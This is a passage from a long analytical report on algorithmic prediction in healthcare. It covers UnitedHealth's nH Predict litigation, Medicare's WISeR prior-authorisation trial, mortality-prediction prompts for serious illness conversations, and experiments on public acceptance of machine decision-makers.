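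Poliana Lopes, the deputy health secretary, replied that staff could register patients without documents and that she would look into the prosecutors' reports. She acknowledged that staff without a university education had sometimes done work connected with regulation, but said this was not the department's current model. Her acknowledgment bears on the department's main answer to the charge of rule by machine, which is that a doctor reviews every request. At 4,500 requests a day and five minutes each, the reviews would take 375 hours a day and require about 16 doctors on duty around the clock. With fewer doctors, either patients would wait longer or the first classification would go through with little scrutiny.

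### Since August

By late August the complaints had become milder. Four town governments in the south-west of the state told Folha da Manhã of improvements, mainly in communication with the centre in Belo Horizonte. Severely ill patients, people with orthopaedic injuries and complex cases still faced long waits, which the towns blamed partly on full hospitals. The court does not appear to have ruled on Juiz de Fora's lawsuit.

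Lima (2026) reports in *Com dívida de R$ 43,4 milhões e crise nos hospitais do SUS* that prosecutors sued the city of Juiz de Fora on 23 November for failing to pass on federal and state money to private hospitals that treat public patients. The city had acknowledged in October that it owed them R$43.4 million, according to Tribuna de Minas' *Ministério Público vai à Justiça por atrasos nos repasses da Prefeitura* (2026), and in November the hospitals restricted care. Patients from 94 towns depend on the city's services. When unpaid hospitals stop taking patients, people wait longer whatever their score, and a comparison of deaths before and after May 2026 would also attribute the effects of those delays to Core.

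## Insurers' predictions and the denial of care in the United States

When a health insurer refuses to pay for treatment, it usually keeps the money, whereas a liver or ventilator that one patient does not get usually goes to another. Patients therefore have a further reason to be suspicious when insurers rely on statistical predictions, because even an accurate prediction can serve the insurer's interests rather than theirs.

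Medicare is the federal insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and for some disabled people. By 2023 just over half of those eligible belonged to Medicare Advantage plans, which private companies run. The government pays these companies a set amount for each member, so they gain by spending less on care.

### From a predicted stay to a cut-off

Many older patients go from hospital to a nursing home or rehabilitation centre to recover. UnitedHealth Group, which sells more Medicare Advantage plans than any other company, bought naviHealth in 2020 for $2.5 billion. NaviHealth had developed nH Predict, a tool that estimates how much of this care a patient will need. Patients suing UnitedHealth say in their *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024) that the tool compares a patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with the records of six million earlier patients,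 then predicts a length of stay and a discharge date.

Suppose the tool has identical data on ten patients, who turn out to need 8, 10, 12, 14, 15, 17, 19, 22, 28 and 35 days of care. The average is 18, so predicting 18 days for each of them is right on average. But none of them needs 18 days, and the prediction is wrong by at least ten days for three of them.

This does little harm if staff use the figure to plan beds. But if the insurer stops paying on day 18, four patients lose 32 days of care between them. The other six have already gone home, so they gain nothing. The insurer pays for 148 days instead of 180, 18% fewer than the patients needed, even though the prediction was not too low.

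The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth did something similar. Citing an investigation by the health news outlet STAT, it alleges that managers set staff a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted days, and disciplined or dismissed those who departed from the prediction. This allegation is much more serious if the target applied to each patient than if it applied to the average of many stays. On an 18-day stay, 1% is about four hours, and none of the ten imaginary patients would recover that close to the predicted time. If the target applied to the average, an accurate tool would meet it without anyone losing care.

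A cut-off could also distort later predictions. If the database recorded when payment stopped instead of when patients recovered, the ten stays would now average 14.8 days. A tool trained on those records would predict 14.8 days for the next ten patients, even if they were just as ill.

### The lawsuit against UnitedHealth

The lead plaintiff is the estate of Gene Lokken, who was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in a fall at home (Wisconsin Law Journal, 2025). His plan stopped covering his care while he was recovering. He and the other plaintiffs appealed, though none completed every stage of the process. The plaintiffs allege costs of up to $70,000, according to the Star Tribune's *Lawsuit alleging UnitedHealthcare used faulty AI to deny coverage advances*.

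The plaintiffs sued in November 2023. They say UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors, knowing that it had a 90% error rate. They base that figure on their claim that patients who appeal win more than 90% of the time, but the share of appeals that succeed can differ from the share of all denials that are wrong. If an insurer issues 10,000 denials, patients appeal 20 of them, and 18 appeals succeed, the reversal rate is 90%. Nobody has examined the other 9,980 denials, so the share of wrong denials could be anything from 0.2% to nearly 100%. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so that share may well be below 90%. Even a complete count of wrong denials would not give the tool's error rate, because it would leave out the predictions that led the insurer to pay.

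The plaintiffs also allege that UnitedHealth pays claims that reach the last stages of appeal to avoid a final ruling. If so, some reversals reflect a legal tactic rather than a mistaken prediction. The complaint's estimate that only 0.2% of patients appeal is also weak, because it comes from a study of plans sold on the Affordable Care Act marketplaces, not Medicare Advantage. Still, if few patients appeal, a high reversal rate is a reason to worry that some of those who gave up were wrongly denied care.

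UnitedHealth denies nearly all of this. A spokesperson told Healthcare Dive that the company does not use nH Predict to decide coverage, and that its decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of each plan. In its *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), UnitedHealth adds that the 90% figure appears to describe Medicare Advantage plans across the market, not just its own.

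In February 2025 federal judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) explains that federal standards for Medicare Advantage override most state law. The two surviving claims, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, depend on a statement in the insurance documents that UnitedHealth's clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. The judge also excused the plaintiffs from completing the appeals process because they alleged that patients who won an appeal soon received another denial, and at this stage he had to assume that their allegations were true.

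The plaintiffs first objected largely to the prediction itself, but their surviving claims are mainly about who or what made the decision. If UnitedHealth promised members that clinicians would decide and then let software decide, it broke the promise even if the software was always right. The plaintiffs reason the same way about damages, saying that members overpaid for their insurance because nH Predict replaced the review that their premiums were supposed to buy.

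In March 2026 a magistrate judge ordered UnitedHealth to hand over internal records. According to Law360's *Estate of Gene B. Lokken, The et al v. UnitedHealth Group, Inc*, the order covered any records on whether the company meant the technology to override doctors. In September the court let UnitedHealth add a defence based on a rule that limits lawsuits over prices filed with a regulator. At that point the court had not certified the case as a class action or decided whether nH Predict caused any of the denials. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Kentucky's *Memorandum Opinion & Order* also let some claims proceed in a similar lawsuit against Humana, another large insurer.

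### What the Senate found

The best public figures on denials come from *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the Democratic majority staff of the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The staff obtained more than 280,000 pages of documents from UnitedHealthcare (UnitedHealth's insurance arm), Humana and CVS, which together covered nearly 60% of Medicare Advantage members. The documents concern prior authorisation, the requirement that a doctor get the insurer's approval before treatment.

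UnitedHealthcare refused 10.9% of requests for care after a hospital stay in 2020, 16.3% in 2021 and 22.7% in 2022. In 2022, UnitedHealthcare and CVS refused such requests at about three times their overall refusal rates, and Humana at more than 16 times its overall rate. Axios (2024) notes that UnitedHealthcare's rate rose while the company was automating its process.

The timing suggests that automation contributed, but the company could also have changed its criteria or received weaker requests in the same years. The rates also do not show how many refusals were wrong. An insurer trying to stop unnecessary care would also examine most closely an expensive service that doctors might overuse. The subcommittee's staff objected to the insurers' aim, concluding from the internal documents that they had put financial gain ahead of medical need.

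### Medicare's own experiment

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself, has rarely required prior authorisation. In January 2026 it began a six-year trial, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model, in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Doctors there who want to be sure of payment for any of 13 services, such as steroid injections for back pain, must now ask a technology company first. The company may use AI to assess the request.

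There is a reasonable case for some kind of check. Yaver (2026), in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?*, criticises WISeR but acknowledges the argument that paying doctors for each service, as Medicare does, encourages them to order too much. Knowles (2026), in *AI is now deciding who gets healthcare in 6 US states*, cites an official estimate that Medicare spent up to $5.8 billion in 2022 on services of minimal benefit. Unnecessary procedures can also injure patients. CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, says in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions* that the trial leaves coverage rules unchanged and excludes emergencies.

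The way CMS pays the companies is harder to defend. They receive a percentage of the savings from their reviews, whereas the contractors that normally process Medicare claims are paid for the cost of their work. As safeguards, CMS pays nothing for a denial overturned on appeal, lets doctors resubmit a request as often as they like, and can expel a company that makes too many mistakes.

CMS also ties pay to scores for accuracy and speed. But a poor score reduces a company's pay by only 5% to 10%, according to records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, sued to obtain (Cohen, 2026, *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). A company that doubled its denials and took the full 10% cut would still earn about 80% more, provided the extra denials saved as much as the original ones, were upheld on any appeal and did not get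 the company expelled.

Software may approve a request on its own, but a clinician must review every denial. This seems sensible because a wrong approval usually does less harm than a wrong denial. However, the clinician works for the company that profits from the denial, and EFF cites research showing that AI recommendations often influence human decisions.

Keith Magnuson, an 83-year-old in Seattle, wanted a procedure for a spinal condition that made it painful to stand. Knowles reports that WISeR refused three times to cover a steroid injection that was part of the procedure. After the third refusal, Magnuson learned that AI had been involved. "I was outraged," he said, asking whether there was "not even another person at the other end". Under CMS's rules, a clinician should have reviewed all three refusals. Either the company broke those rules or nobody made the clinician's role clear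 to Magnuson. A nominal human review can do little to make a decision seem legitimate if the patient never hears about it.

Many other complaints are about delay and paperwork. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, a 65-year-old cattle farmer in Oklahoma who spent ten hours on the road for one injection because nobody had warned him that he needed approval. CMS promised most answers within 72 hours, but one request was pending for 83 days. Doctors in Ohio described patients who were in tears as they waited. Innovaccer, the company handling requests there, had told CMS before the launch that it would approve every request automatically until its software was ready. At least some of the early trouble in Ohio therefore came from a rushed launch rather than from AI refusing care.

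Elsewhere, two of the companies turned down more than 20,000 requests in three months, and one, Virtix, refused more than it approved. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that CMS wrote to Virtix about its "denial patterns". As with the Senate's figures, nobody has published how many of these refusals were correct.

The first study of WISeR's effects compared the six states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that patients received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected in the first six months, and nearly 20% fewer of the other services studied. The gap narrowed after the first three months. The lead author, Hannah Neprash, says the study cannot show whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. The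 data would show the same fall in use whether companies blocked useless injections, companies blocked useful ones, or doctors stopped requesting them.

The trial's legal basis is also in dispute. In May the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, concluded that the document launching WISeR "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over some claims to the companies, and that CMS should have sent it to Congress first. This objection is about who decides, and it does not depend on how patients feel or how accurate the reviews are. In July the Senate voted 50 to 46 against taking up a resolution to repeal WISeR. The temporary spending law that left WISeR running expires on 11 December 2026, and Hanson notes that the next spending bill could be used to stop it.

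### Laws that require a clinician

Some states have responded to automated denials by regulating who can deny care. California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, lets insurers use AI in reviews, but only a doctor or another qualified professional may refuse or delay care as medically unnecessary. In 2025, Arizona and Texas, both part of the WISeR trial, passed laws restricting automated denials.

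SB 1120 also bars AI tools from basing decisions solely on group data. This reflects the idea that people have a claim to be judged as individuals, and it would rule out stopping payment on day 18 just because similar patients needed 18 days on average. A reviewer examining the patient on day 17 could see whether she could climb her stairs yet, which is better evidence than any forecast made on the day she arrived.

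These laws probably do little for patients like Lokken. The federal statute that defeated most of his estate's claims also overrides state rules on Medicare Advantage plans, except those on licensing and solvency. CMS addressed part of this problem in February 2024, when it told these plans that they may use an algorithm to predict length of stay but may not end care based on that prediction alone.

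Neither approach removes the financial incentive. A doctor employed by an insurer can examine each patient individually and still apply a standard that is too strict.

### Whose costs count

The ten imaginary patients show how much depends on whose costs the insurer counts. Suppose it must fix one number of days for all of them in advance and pay for every day, used or not. Some patients will then get days they don't need, and others will miss days they do need. The best number depends on how bad a missed day is compared with an unneeded one:

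| A missed day counts | Best number of days |
| --- | --- |
| Eight times as much as an unneeded day | 28 |
| The same | 15 to 17 |
| A third as much | 12 |
| Not at all | 0 |

In the first row, a missed day counts as much as eight unneeded ones. Extending the limit from 27 days to 28 is worthwhile because it pays for eight unneeded days but prevents two missed ones, which count as 16. Adding a 29th day is not worthwhile, because it would pay for nine unneeded days and prevent only one missed one. Every row uses the same data and forecast. An insurer that cared only about its own spending would pay for no days at all if its contract, the regulator and the risk of losing customers didn't stop it.

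In the British liver scheme, younger patients object that the score counts the wrong benefits to patients, but the transplant service does not make money by choosing one patient over another. Patients who accuse an insurer of optimising its own costs could fully accept statistical optimisation, and even want more of it, if its aim were their recovery.

Saving money can serve the public, however. Medicare is funded largely by taxpayers, and money it spends on a useless injection is not available for other care. That is a reason to review requests, but not to give the reviewer a share of the savings. The argument is also stronger for a public programme than for a company that can pass the savings on to its shareholders.

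It is not clear how much of the anger is about money. Senators, lawyers and campaigners emphasise money, but Magnuson objected to the machine and Curry to the extra journeys. CMS could learn more by paying the companies a flat fee per review in some of the six states while leaving the software and the rules unchanged. A fall in denials there would show that the incentive had been affecting decisions. If patients who knew about the flat fee were just as angry about a refusal, they were probably objecting to something other than who profits.

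## Predictions of death that prompt a conversation instead of deciding treatment

Some American hospitals and cancer clinics predict which patients may die within months, but use the predictions only to prompt doctors to ask those patients what they want. These systems seem to have provoked little anger, but few of the patients know about them. An insurer, by contrast, can use a less alarming prediction to stop paying for a patient's care. According to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a review from August 2026, predicting death and survival is the most studied use of machine learning in palliative care, which relieves the symptoms and distress of serious illness.

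### From the records to the conversation

Doctors tend to overestimate how long seriously ill patients will live. *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians* (Manz, Parikh and colleagues, 2020) cites research in which cancer doctors correctly identified fewer than half of their patients who would die within 6 to 12 months. Most people with cancer die without any record that a doctor discussed their goals with them. A "serious illness conversation" is a structured version of that discussion, in which a clinician asks what the patient understands about the illness and what matters most to them. A patient might want every possible treatment or prefer a few good weeks at home.

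The system that Manz and colleagues tested at the University of Pennsylvania works like this:

1. Every Thursday, software reads the electronic records of patients who have a cancer appointment the following week.
2. It estimates each patient's risk of dying within 180 days.
3. It leaves out anyone whose risk is below 10%, then lists up to six patients with the highest risks for each clinician.
4. The clinician can look at the list, which describes these as patients "who may benefit" from a conversation, and can cancel the reminder for any of them.
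5. On the morning of the appointment, the clinician gets a text message suggesting the conversation, unless one has taken place in the past two months.
6. The clinician decides whether to have it.

Clinicians also got a weekly email comparing their number of conversations with their colleagues'. The trial tested all of these measures together, so it can't show how much the prediction contributed.

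### The Pennsylvania trials

The researchers divided nine clinics into eight groups. For the first four weeks no group used the system, and every four weeks after that two more groups, in random order, began using it. The researchers could then compare clinics that were using the system with clinics that were not yet using it, and each clinic before and after it began. The trial ran from June to November 2019 and included 14,607 patients. Clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.6% of appointments with high-risk patients before the system started and at 15.2% afterwards.

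In *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023) extended the results to 40 weeks and 20,506 patients and looked at the care of those who died.

| | Without the system | With it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Appointments with high-risk patients that included a conversation | 3.4% | 13.5% |
| Dying patients who had cancer drugs in their last 14 days | 10.4% | 7.5% |
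| Dying patients who were in intensive care in their last 30 days | 16.9% | 15.7% |
| Dying patients who died in hospital | 11.7% | 11.9% |
| Dying patients who entered a hospice programme | 59.6% | 60.6% |

Only the changes in the first two rows were statistically significant. Even the fall in drug treatment is hard to attribute to the conversations that the software prompted, because the fall among high-risk patients was smaller (from 8.3% to 7.2%) and not significant. The researchers did not measure patients' mood or quality of life.

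Ravi Parikh, one of the researchers, told Relias Media that a small number of enthusiastic doctors accounted for most of the increase in conversations (*Tool Identifies Patients in Need of Serious Illness Conversations*). The cancer centre still made the reminders routine. Takvorian, Gabriel and colleagues (2024) then tried also showing clinicians how they compared with colleagues and giving patients a short questionnaire to prepare them for the conversation (*Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*). With both additions, 14.1% of high-risk patients had a recorded conversation within six months, compared with 11.2% of those whose clinicians got only the reminders.

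### Trials and hospital systems since 2025

A newer trial in Tennessee, reported in *Algorithm-Based Palliative Care in Patients With Cancer* (Parikh, Ferrell and colleagues, 2025), went further than a reminder. It used a points score adapted from national guidelines to find people with advanced cancer who might need palliative care. If the cancer doctor did not object within 48 hours, a nurse phoned the patient and offered an appointment with a palliative care specialist. Of 296 patients in clinics with this system, 44% saw a specialist within 12 weeks, compared with 8% of 266 patients in other clinics. Among those who died, 6.5% of patients in clinics with the system had cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 16.1% in the other clinics. Quality of life did not improve, and neither did patients' sense that staff listened to them, though about half of the final questionnaires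 were missing.

Results in hospitals have varied. In *Impact of Prognostic Notifications on Inpatient Advance Care Planning*, Ma, Kilpatrick and colleagues (2025) randomised 70 hospital doctors to receive alerts or not. Doctors who got alerts recorded a planning conversation with 34.7% of their high-risk patients, compared with 19.6% for the other doctors. But the share of patients who had such a conversation with any clinician did not rise significantly, so part of the increase may reflect a change in who held the conversation.

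The largest recent deployment is in eight hospitals of the BJC HealthCare system. *Improving End-of-Life Care through AI-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Saleska, Moore and colleagues, 2025) reports that recorded conversations rose from 1.2% of encounters in 2021 to 6.7% in 2024. There was no comparison group, and the programme also trained clinicians and expanded palliative care. *A Machine Learning-Based Clinical Decision Support System to Improve End-of-Life Care* (November 2025) reports that the University of Missouri's system was much less accurate in use than in development, and that the university withdrew it after 16 months.

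A risk figure probably has little effect unless someone has to respond to it. *Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (May 2026) describes a small trial in which doctors could see the risk that some kidney transplant patients would lose the kidney within a year. Of these patients, 39% reported a conversation about what to do next, compared with 40% of the other patients in the trial.

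### Why these systems have caused less anger

A reminder to have a conversation does not refuse treatment, and the conversation takes nothing from other patients as obvious as a liver transplant does when it leaves someone else waiting. The score also goes to a clinician as advice, an arrangement that researchers have tested in experiments on trust in machines.

Mistakes also do less harm when a prediction only prompts a conversation. In the longer Pennsylvania follow-up, the software rated 2,261 patients as high-risk, and 1,466 of them (65%) were still alive at the end. Denying treatment to all of them would have been indefensible. Using the same predictions to prompt conversations is much easier to defend, because Manz and colleagues consider these conversations appropriate at any stage of cancer. An unnecessary conversation takes some time and may cause some distress.

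This explanation is plausible, but each part of it is weaker than it first seems.

### Competition for the clinician's time

Patients do compete for places on a list of six. If a clinician is due to see nine patients with a risk above 10%, three get no reminder, though they would have had one in a quieter week. Specialist appointments are even scarcer. Parikh and colleagues say staff shortages make it necessary to sort referrals by need, and the nurse in their trial used the score to decide how urgent each appointment was. This is triage, though losing a place in this queue matters much less than losing a ventilator.

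The cut-offs are partly a matter of convenience. Pennsylvania used a 10% risk of death within six months, and BJC used a score of 25%. *Applications of Machine Learning in Palliative Care*, a 2023 review, calls such cut-offs "somewhat arbitrary". Lowering one would catch more of the people who will die but would also give busy staff more names. At Pennsylvania, 622 of the 1,417 patients who died (44%) had not been above the cut-off. *Building a presence*, a 2026 study of six health systems, reports the opposite problem, that algorithms picked out many patients whom staff judged unsuitable or who declined the service.

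According to the same 2023 review, the risk of death is only a proxy for the need for palliative care. Someone in severe pain with years to live may need a specialist more than someone who is comfortable and has months left. The person in pain could object to the system's aim, much as patients could object to ImpactPro's use of cost as a proxy for need. However, doctors can still refer anyone. At Pennsylvania, conversations also became more common with patients below the cut-off, rising from 0.9% of their appointments to 3.0%.

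### Whether a low prediction steers treatment

The clinician's role depends on what happens by default. In Pennsylvania, no conversation takes place unless the clinician acts, whereas in Tennessee a nurse phones the patient unless a doctor objects. The Tennessee doctors objected for only 31 of 296 patients. They may have agreed with the other referrals or not have objected in time. Patients refused more often, and 37% of those offered an appointment declined it.

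Some clinicians expect predictions to affect treatment directly. Krishnamurthy, Besculides and colleagues interviewed 19 clinicians about a planned system for predicting death within six months (*Multidisciplinary clinician perceptions on utility of a machine learning tool*, 2025). One cancer doctor welcomed data that would help explain to families "why not offering chemotherapy is reasonable". Emergency staff quoted in *Ethical considerations in implementing AI for mortality prediction in the emergency department* feared that predictions would be used this way, and one compared it to "giving the patient a death sentence".

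Saleska, Van Vleck and colleagues (2026), in *We want them to trust us, but can we trust them?*, examined 1,830 responses by BJC doctors to the alerts. The doctors disagreed with 15.7%. When they agreed, they were much more likely to hold a conversation, refer the patient to palliative care or change the resuscitation instructions. Yet among these patients, who were all above the cut-off, the doctors' agreement predicted death within 30 days only slightly better than chance. Doctors who already thought a patient was dying would have been more likely to agree, so the study does not show that the alerts caused the changes. Still, major decisions can follow an alert even when nobody can tell very accurately which of these patients will die soon.

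Doctors who treat patients less because of a prediction of death can make it come true. *The PALLI-AI Framework*, a checklist published in September 2026, raises this risk. Suppose software gives 100 patients a 40% risk of death, but only 30% would die with full treatment. Their doctors believe the figure and hold back treatment from half of them, whose risk rises to 50%. Then 15 of the 50 fully treated patients die, as do 25 of the other 50, for a total of 40. The score looks perfectly calibrated, although it was too pessimistic and contributed to ten extra deaths.

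The Tennessee trial showed no sign of this. Within 24 weeks, 31.1% of patients in the clinics with the system died, compared with 32.7% elsewhere. But with 562 patients, the trial could have missed a modest difference.

A high predicted risk can also lead to more treatment. In a trial with 15,965 hospital patients, software used heart tracings to estimate each patient's risk of death and warned the doctor when it was high. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports that high-risk patients whose doctors got the warning received more intensive care. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients died with the warnings and 4.3% without, according to *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a 2026 review. The hospital chooses, when it designs the alert, whether a warning of death should prompt more treatment or a conversation about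 comfort care.

Researchers usually count less drug treatment near death as an improvement, in line with national guidelines. But of the Pennsylvania patients who answered the questionnaire in Takvorian's trial, 62% were willing to go through "everything" for a chance to live longer. Less treatment is an improvement for them only if they changed their minds after an honest conversation, and the trials did not record whether care matched what patients wanted. Saleska and colleagues also list lower costs among the benefits of these conversations, so a hospital that gains from the savings could face a milder version of the suspicion insurers face.

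### What patients are not told

The lack of complaints is weak evidence that patients accept these systems, because people cannot object to a score they have never heard of. In 2020 STAT investigated hospital software that predicted deaths, complications and discharge dates, and found that patients often knew nothing about it. Its reporters could not find any patient who had learned afterwards that undisclosed AI had guided their care.

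Hospitals told STAT that they did not need consent because the software was part of normal operations, not research. Ethics boards waived consent for the Pennsylvania and Tennessee trials because they judged the risk to be minimal. Karyn Baum, a doctor who led the introduction of a discharge-planning tool in Minnesota, compared mentioning it to telling patients that an X-ray had decided they could go home. The comparison is imperfect because patients know when they have had an X-ray. A Dallas hospital, however, asked patients to agree before it used a tool that predicts death within 48 hours.

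Stanford's hospital decided not to show the probability even to its clinicians. Ron Li, a leader of the project, thought that the number was not accurate enough and that clinicians could not interpret it properly (quoted in Robbins 2020). These are good reasons to keep the number from patients too, but not to hide that the hospital uses the software.

People differ on whether they want to be told that AI is involved in their care. Three of four seriously ill patients told STAT they would not want to know if such a tool was advising their doctor. The fourth, kidney patient Paul Conway, insisted on being told and dismissed the worry that it would derail the conversation, saying "Woe to the professional" whose patient might ask questions. *Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025) cites a larger survey in which 63% of American adults said it was "very true" that they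 would want to be notified about AI in their care. Neither result shows what people would want to hear about a prediction of their own death.

Takvorian's questionnaire came closer. Of the patients who answered, 88% wanted "all the details" from their care team. But only about half of the patients who received it replied, so those who wanted all the details made up 45% of everyone asked, and the question did not mention a computed score.

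Clinicians worry more about how the number will affect patients. A social worker in Krishnamurthy's study said many of her Chinese immigrant patients wanted a definite figure so they could prepare for death and plan the funeral. A cancer doctor in the same study feared disturbing the peace that some patients reach as they decline. Family doctors in training, interviewed for *Perspectives of family medicine residents on artificial intelligence for survival estimation*, thought patients had to be the ones to choose whether to know how much time they had left.

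Parsons, Buckley and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, asked 13 people with an aggressive brain cancer, 14 caregivers and 15 surgeons about such predictions. All three groups thought a prediction could help with planning, and all were uneasy about software replacing the surgeon's judgement. Some patients and caregivers feared that a prediction could take away hope.

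Much of this disagreement is about the predicted risk of death. A hospital can withhold that number and still tell every patient that it uses software to suggest when doctors should discuss patients' wishes with them. Doctors can then ask each patient how much they want to know. But patients may take any such conversation as a sign that the software has predicted their death. At Pennsylvania they would often have been wrong, because 752 of the 1,262 conversations recorded while the system was running were with patients whose predicted risk was below the cut-off.

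## Experiments on whether people accept a machine as the one who decides

The palliative care systems leave the decision to a doctor. Psychologists have tested how much it matters who decides by describing the same decision to different people and changing only who makes it. Most people prefer a human to make life-and-death decisions, even when a machine would make the same choice. But many accept a machine if it gets better results, and in some tasks people trust an algorithm more than a person.

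### The same decision by a doctor or a computer

In *People Are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions* (2018), Bigman and Gray report nine studies of driving, legal, medical and military decisions. The participants were Americans and Canadians recruited online, about 240 in a typical study. Usually half read that a human makes the decision and half that a computer does. They then rated on a five-point scale how acceptable it was for that human or computer to decide.

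In the medical scenario, a car has hit a child called Jason, who will probably be paralysed. An operation could repair his spine but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents. Either a doctor or a computer system called HealthComp decides to operate.

| Decision | Human | Machine | Gap in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Life-and-death choices while driving | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
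| Granting parole | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Missile strike that misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.77 | 1.65 | 1.03 |
| Operation after which Jason dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Operation after which Jason recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

The last column divides each gap by the typical spread of people's answers, and psychologists usually call 0.5 a medium effect. People preferred the doctor even when the operation succeeded, so worry about a bad result doesn't fully explain their preference. But some participants may still have doubted the system's predictions, since one success does not prove that a system is reliable.

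Another study removed most of that doubt by telling participants how often the doctor and the computer succeeded. When both succeeded in 75% of cases, 7% of participants chose the computer. When the computer succeeded in 95% and the doctor in 75%, 72% of a second group chose the computer. Because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random, the difference suggests that about 65% of people object to the computer deciding, but not enough to accept 20 more failures in every 100 cases. Another 28% would accept those failures to have the doctor decide.

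A higher success rate no longer made a significant difference when participants saw only one decider. They all learned that doctors succeed in 75% of cases on average, then each rated either a doctor or a computer with a success rate of 75% or 95%. A computer that succeeded 95% of the time scored 2.63 and an average doctor scored 2.94, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance.

Patients usually judge a machine's decision without seeing a doctor's record for comparison, as when a score keeps someone waiting for a liver. A health minister choosing between two systems sees the records of both, and could easily overestimate how well patients will accept the decision.

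Bigman and Gray also asked 100 people to choose among three ways of deciding Jason's case. Ninety-six wanted the doctor to decide, 64 of them with the computer's advice and 32 without it. Four wanted the computer to decide.

### What people think a machine lacks

Bigman and Gray explain these results by perceived mind, which has two parts: agency, the capacity to think and plan, and experience, the capacity to feel. Participants in the parole study rated the computer 2.73 out of 5 for agency and 1.20 for experience, and rated a human committee 3.88 and 3.70. Adjusting for these ratings reduced the gap in acceptability by 60%.

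This evidence is weaker than it seems, because someone who dislikes the idea of a computer granting parole may rate its mind lower for that reason. A better test varies how much mind the decider appears to have. The researchers gave HealthComp an expressive voice and had it describe its own emotions. People attributed more feeling to it (1.95, versus 1.14 for a flat voice) but did not find its decision significantly more acceptable (2.43 versus 2.29). Bigman and Gray suggest that a computer with apparent feelings is unsettling, which may have cancelled out any benefit.

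The results fit the theory better when the decider was human. Participants found an army officer's decision about a missile strike less acceptable if he was described as having little ability to think (2.71 versus 3.27) or little ability to feel (2.76 versus 3.24). People seem to want a decider who can understand and feel, but a simulated voice does not persuade them that a computer can.

Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge proposed a different explanation in *Resistance to Medical Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They argued that people expect a computer to neglect what is unique about them. According to the summary of their work in *Who should decide how limited healthcare resources are prioritized?* (Rolison, Gooding and colleagues, 2024), participants preferred a doctor's assessment even when they knew that the computer performed at least as well. They resisted the computer more if they saw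 themselves as different from other people, and less when the assessment was for an average person.

Patients who worry that a computer neglects their uniqueness may be objecting to its prediction, because it could miss a fact that would change their chances. Better data could answer that objection. But some patients may want a person to consider their case individually even if this would not change the result. A more detailed score would not satisfy them, because their objection is to the procedure.

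### Errors, advice and control

Other experiments use forecasts, which researchers can check against a right answer. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five of these, with 2,367 participants in total. In the first, people used data from real business students' applications to predict how well the students had done. Some participants first watched a statistical model make 15 forecasts and saw the true result after each. Others made 15 forecasts themselves, did both, or did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's forecasts or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

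The model was more accurate than people in all five experiments. Yet participants who had watched it perform were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it do better than a person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

People who have not seen an algorithm's mistakes can be willing to trust it. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Logg, Minson and Moore asked people to make estimates, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, and then offered them advice. Participants followed the advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. This preference weakened when they had to choose between the algorithm's answer and their own, and it was also weaker among professional forecasters. In most of these experiments, the algorithm only gave advice and the participant made the final estimate, much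 like the doctor whom 64 people chose for Jason.

People are also more willing to use a model when they can adjust its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked 288 people to predict 20 students' results on a maths test. Participants could use a model that they knew was wrong by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to take its forecasts unchanged or not use it, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. People in the second group who chose the model moved its forecasts by less than five percentiles on average. Both the second group and a third, which could overrule ten forecasts, made more accurate predictions than the first. A later experiment in the same paper found that the size of the permitted adjustment hardly affected how many people chose the model.

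Letting doctors adjust a hospital score slightly might therefore make them more willing to accept it. In Minas Gerais, Rebeca Molina's sister complained that the system would not accept a score above 6.8. But unlike doctors, the people in the laboratory had no patients to protect. If every doctor added one point, the order of the queue would stay the same, but if only some did, their patients would move ahead of others who were just as ill.

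A patient also cannot override the machine, and it is less clear that people are reassured when someone else can. Kramer, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2018), in *When Do People Want AI to Make Decisions?*, surveyed three groups of about 100 people on 18 kinds of decision. They told some participants that humans could override the computer and others that humans could not. This made no significant difference to whether people preferred a computer or a human.

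### Livers and waiting lists

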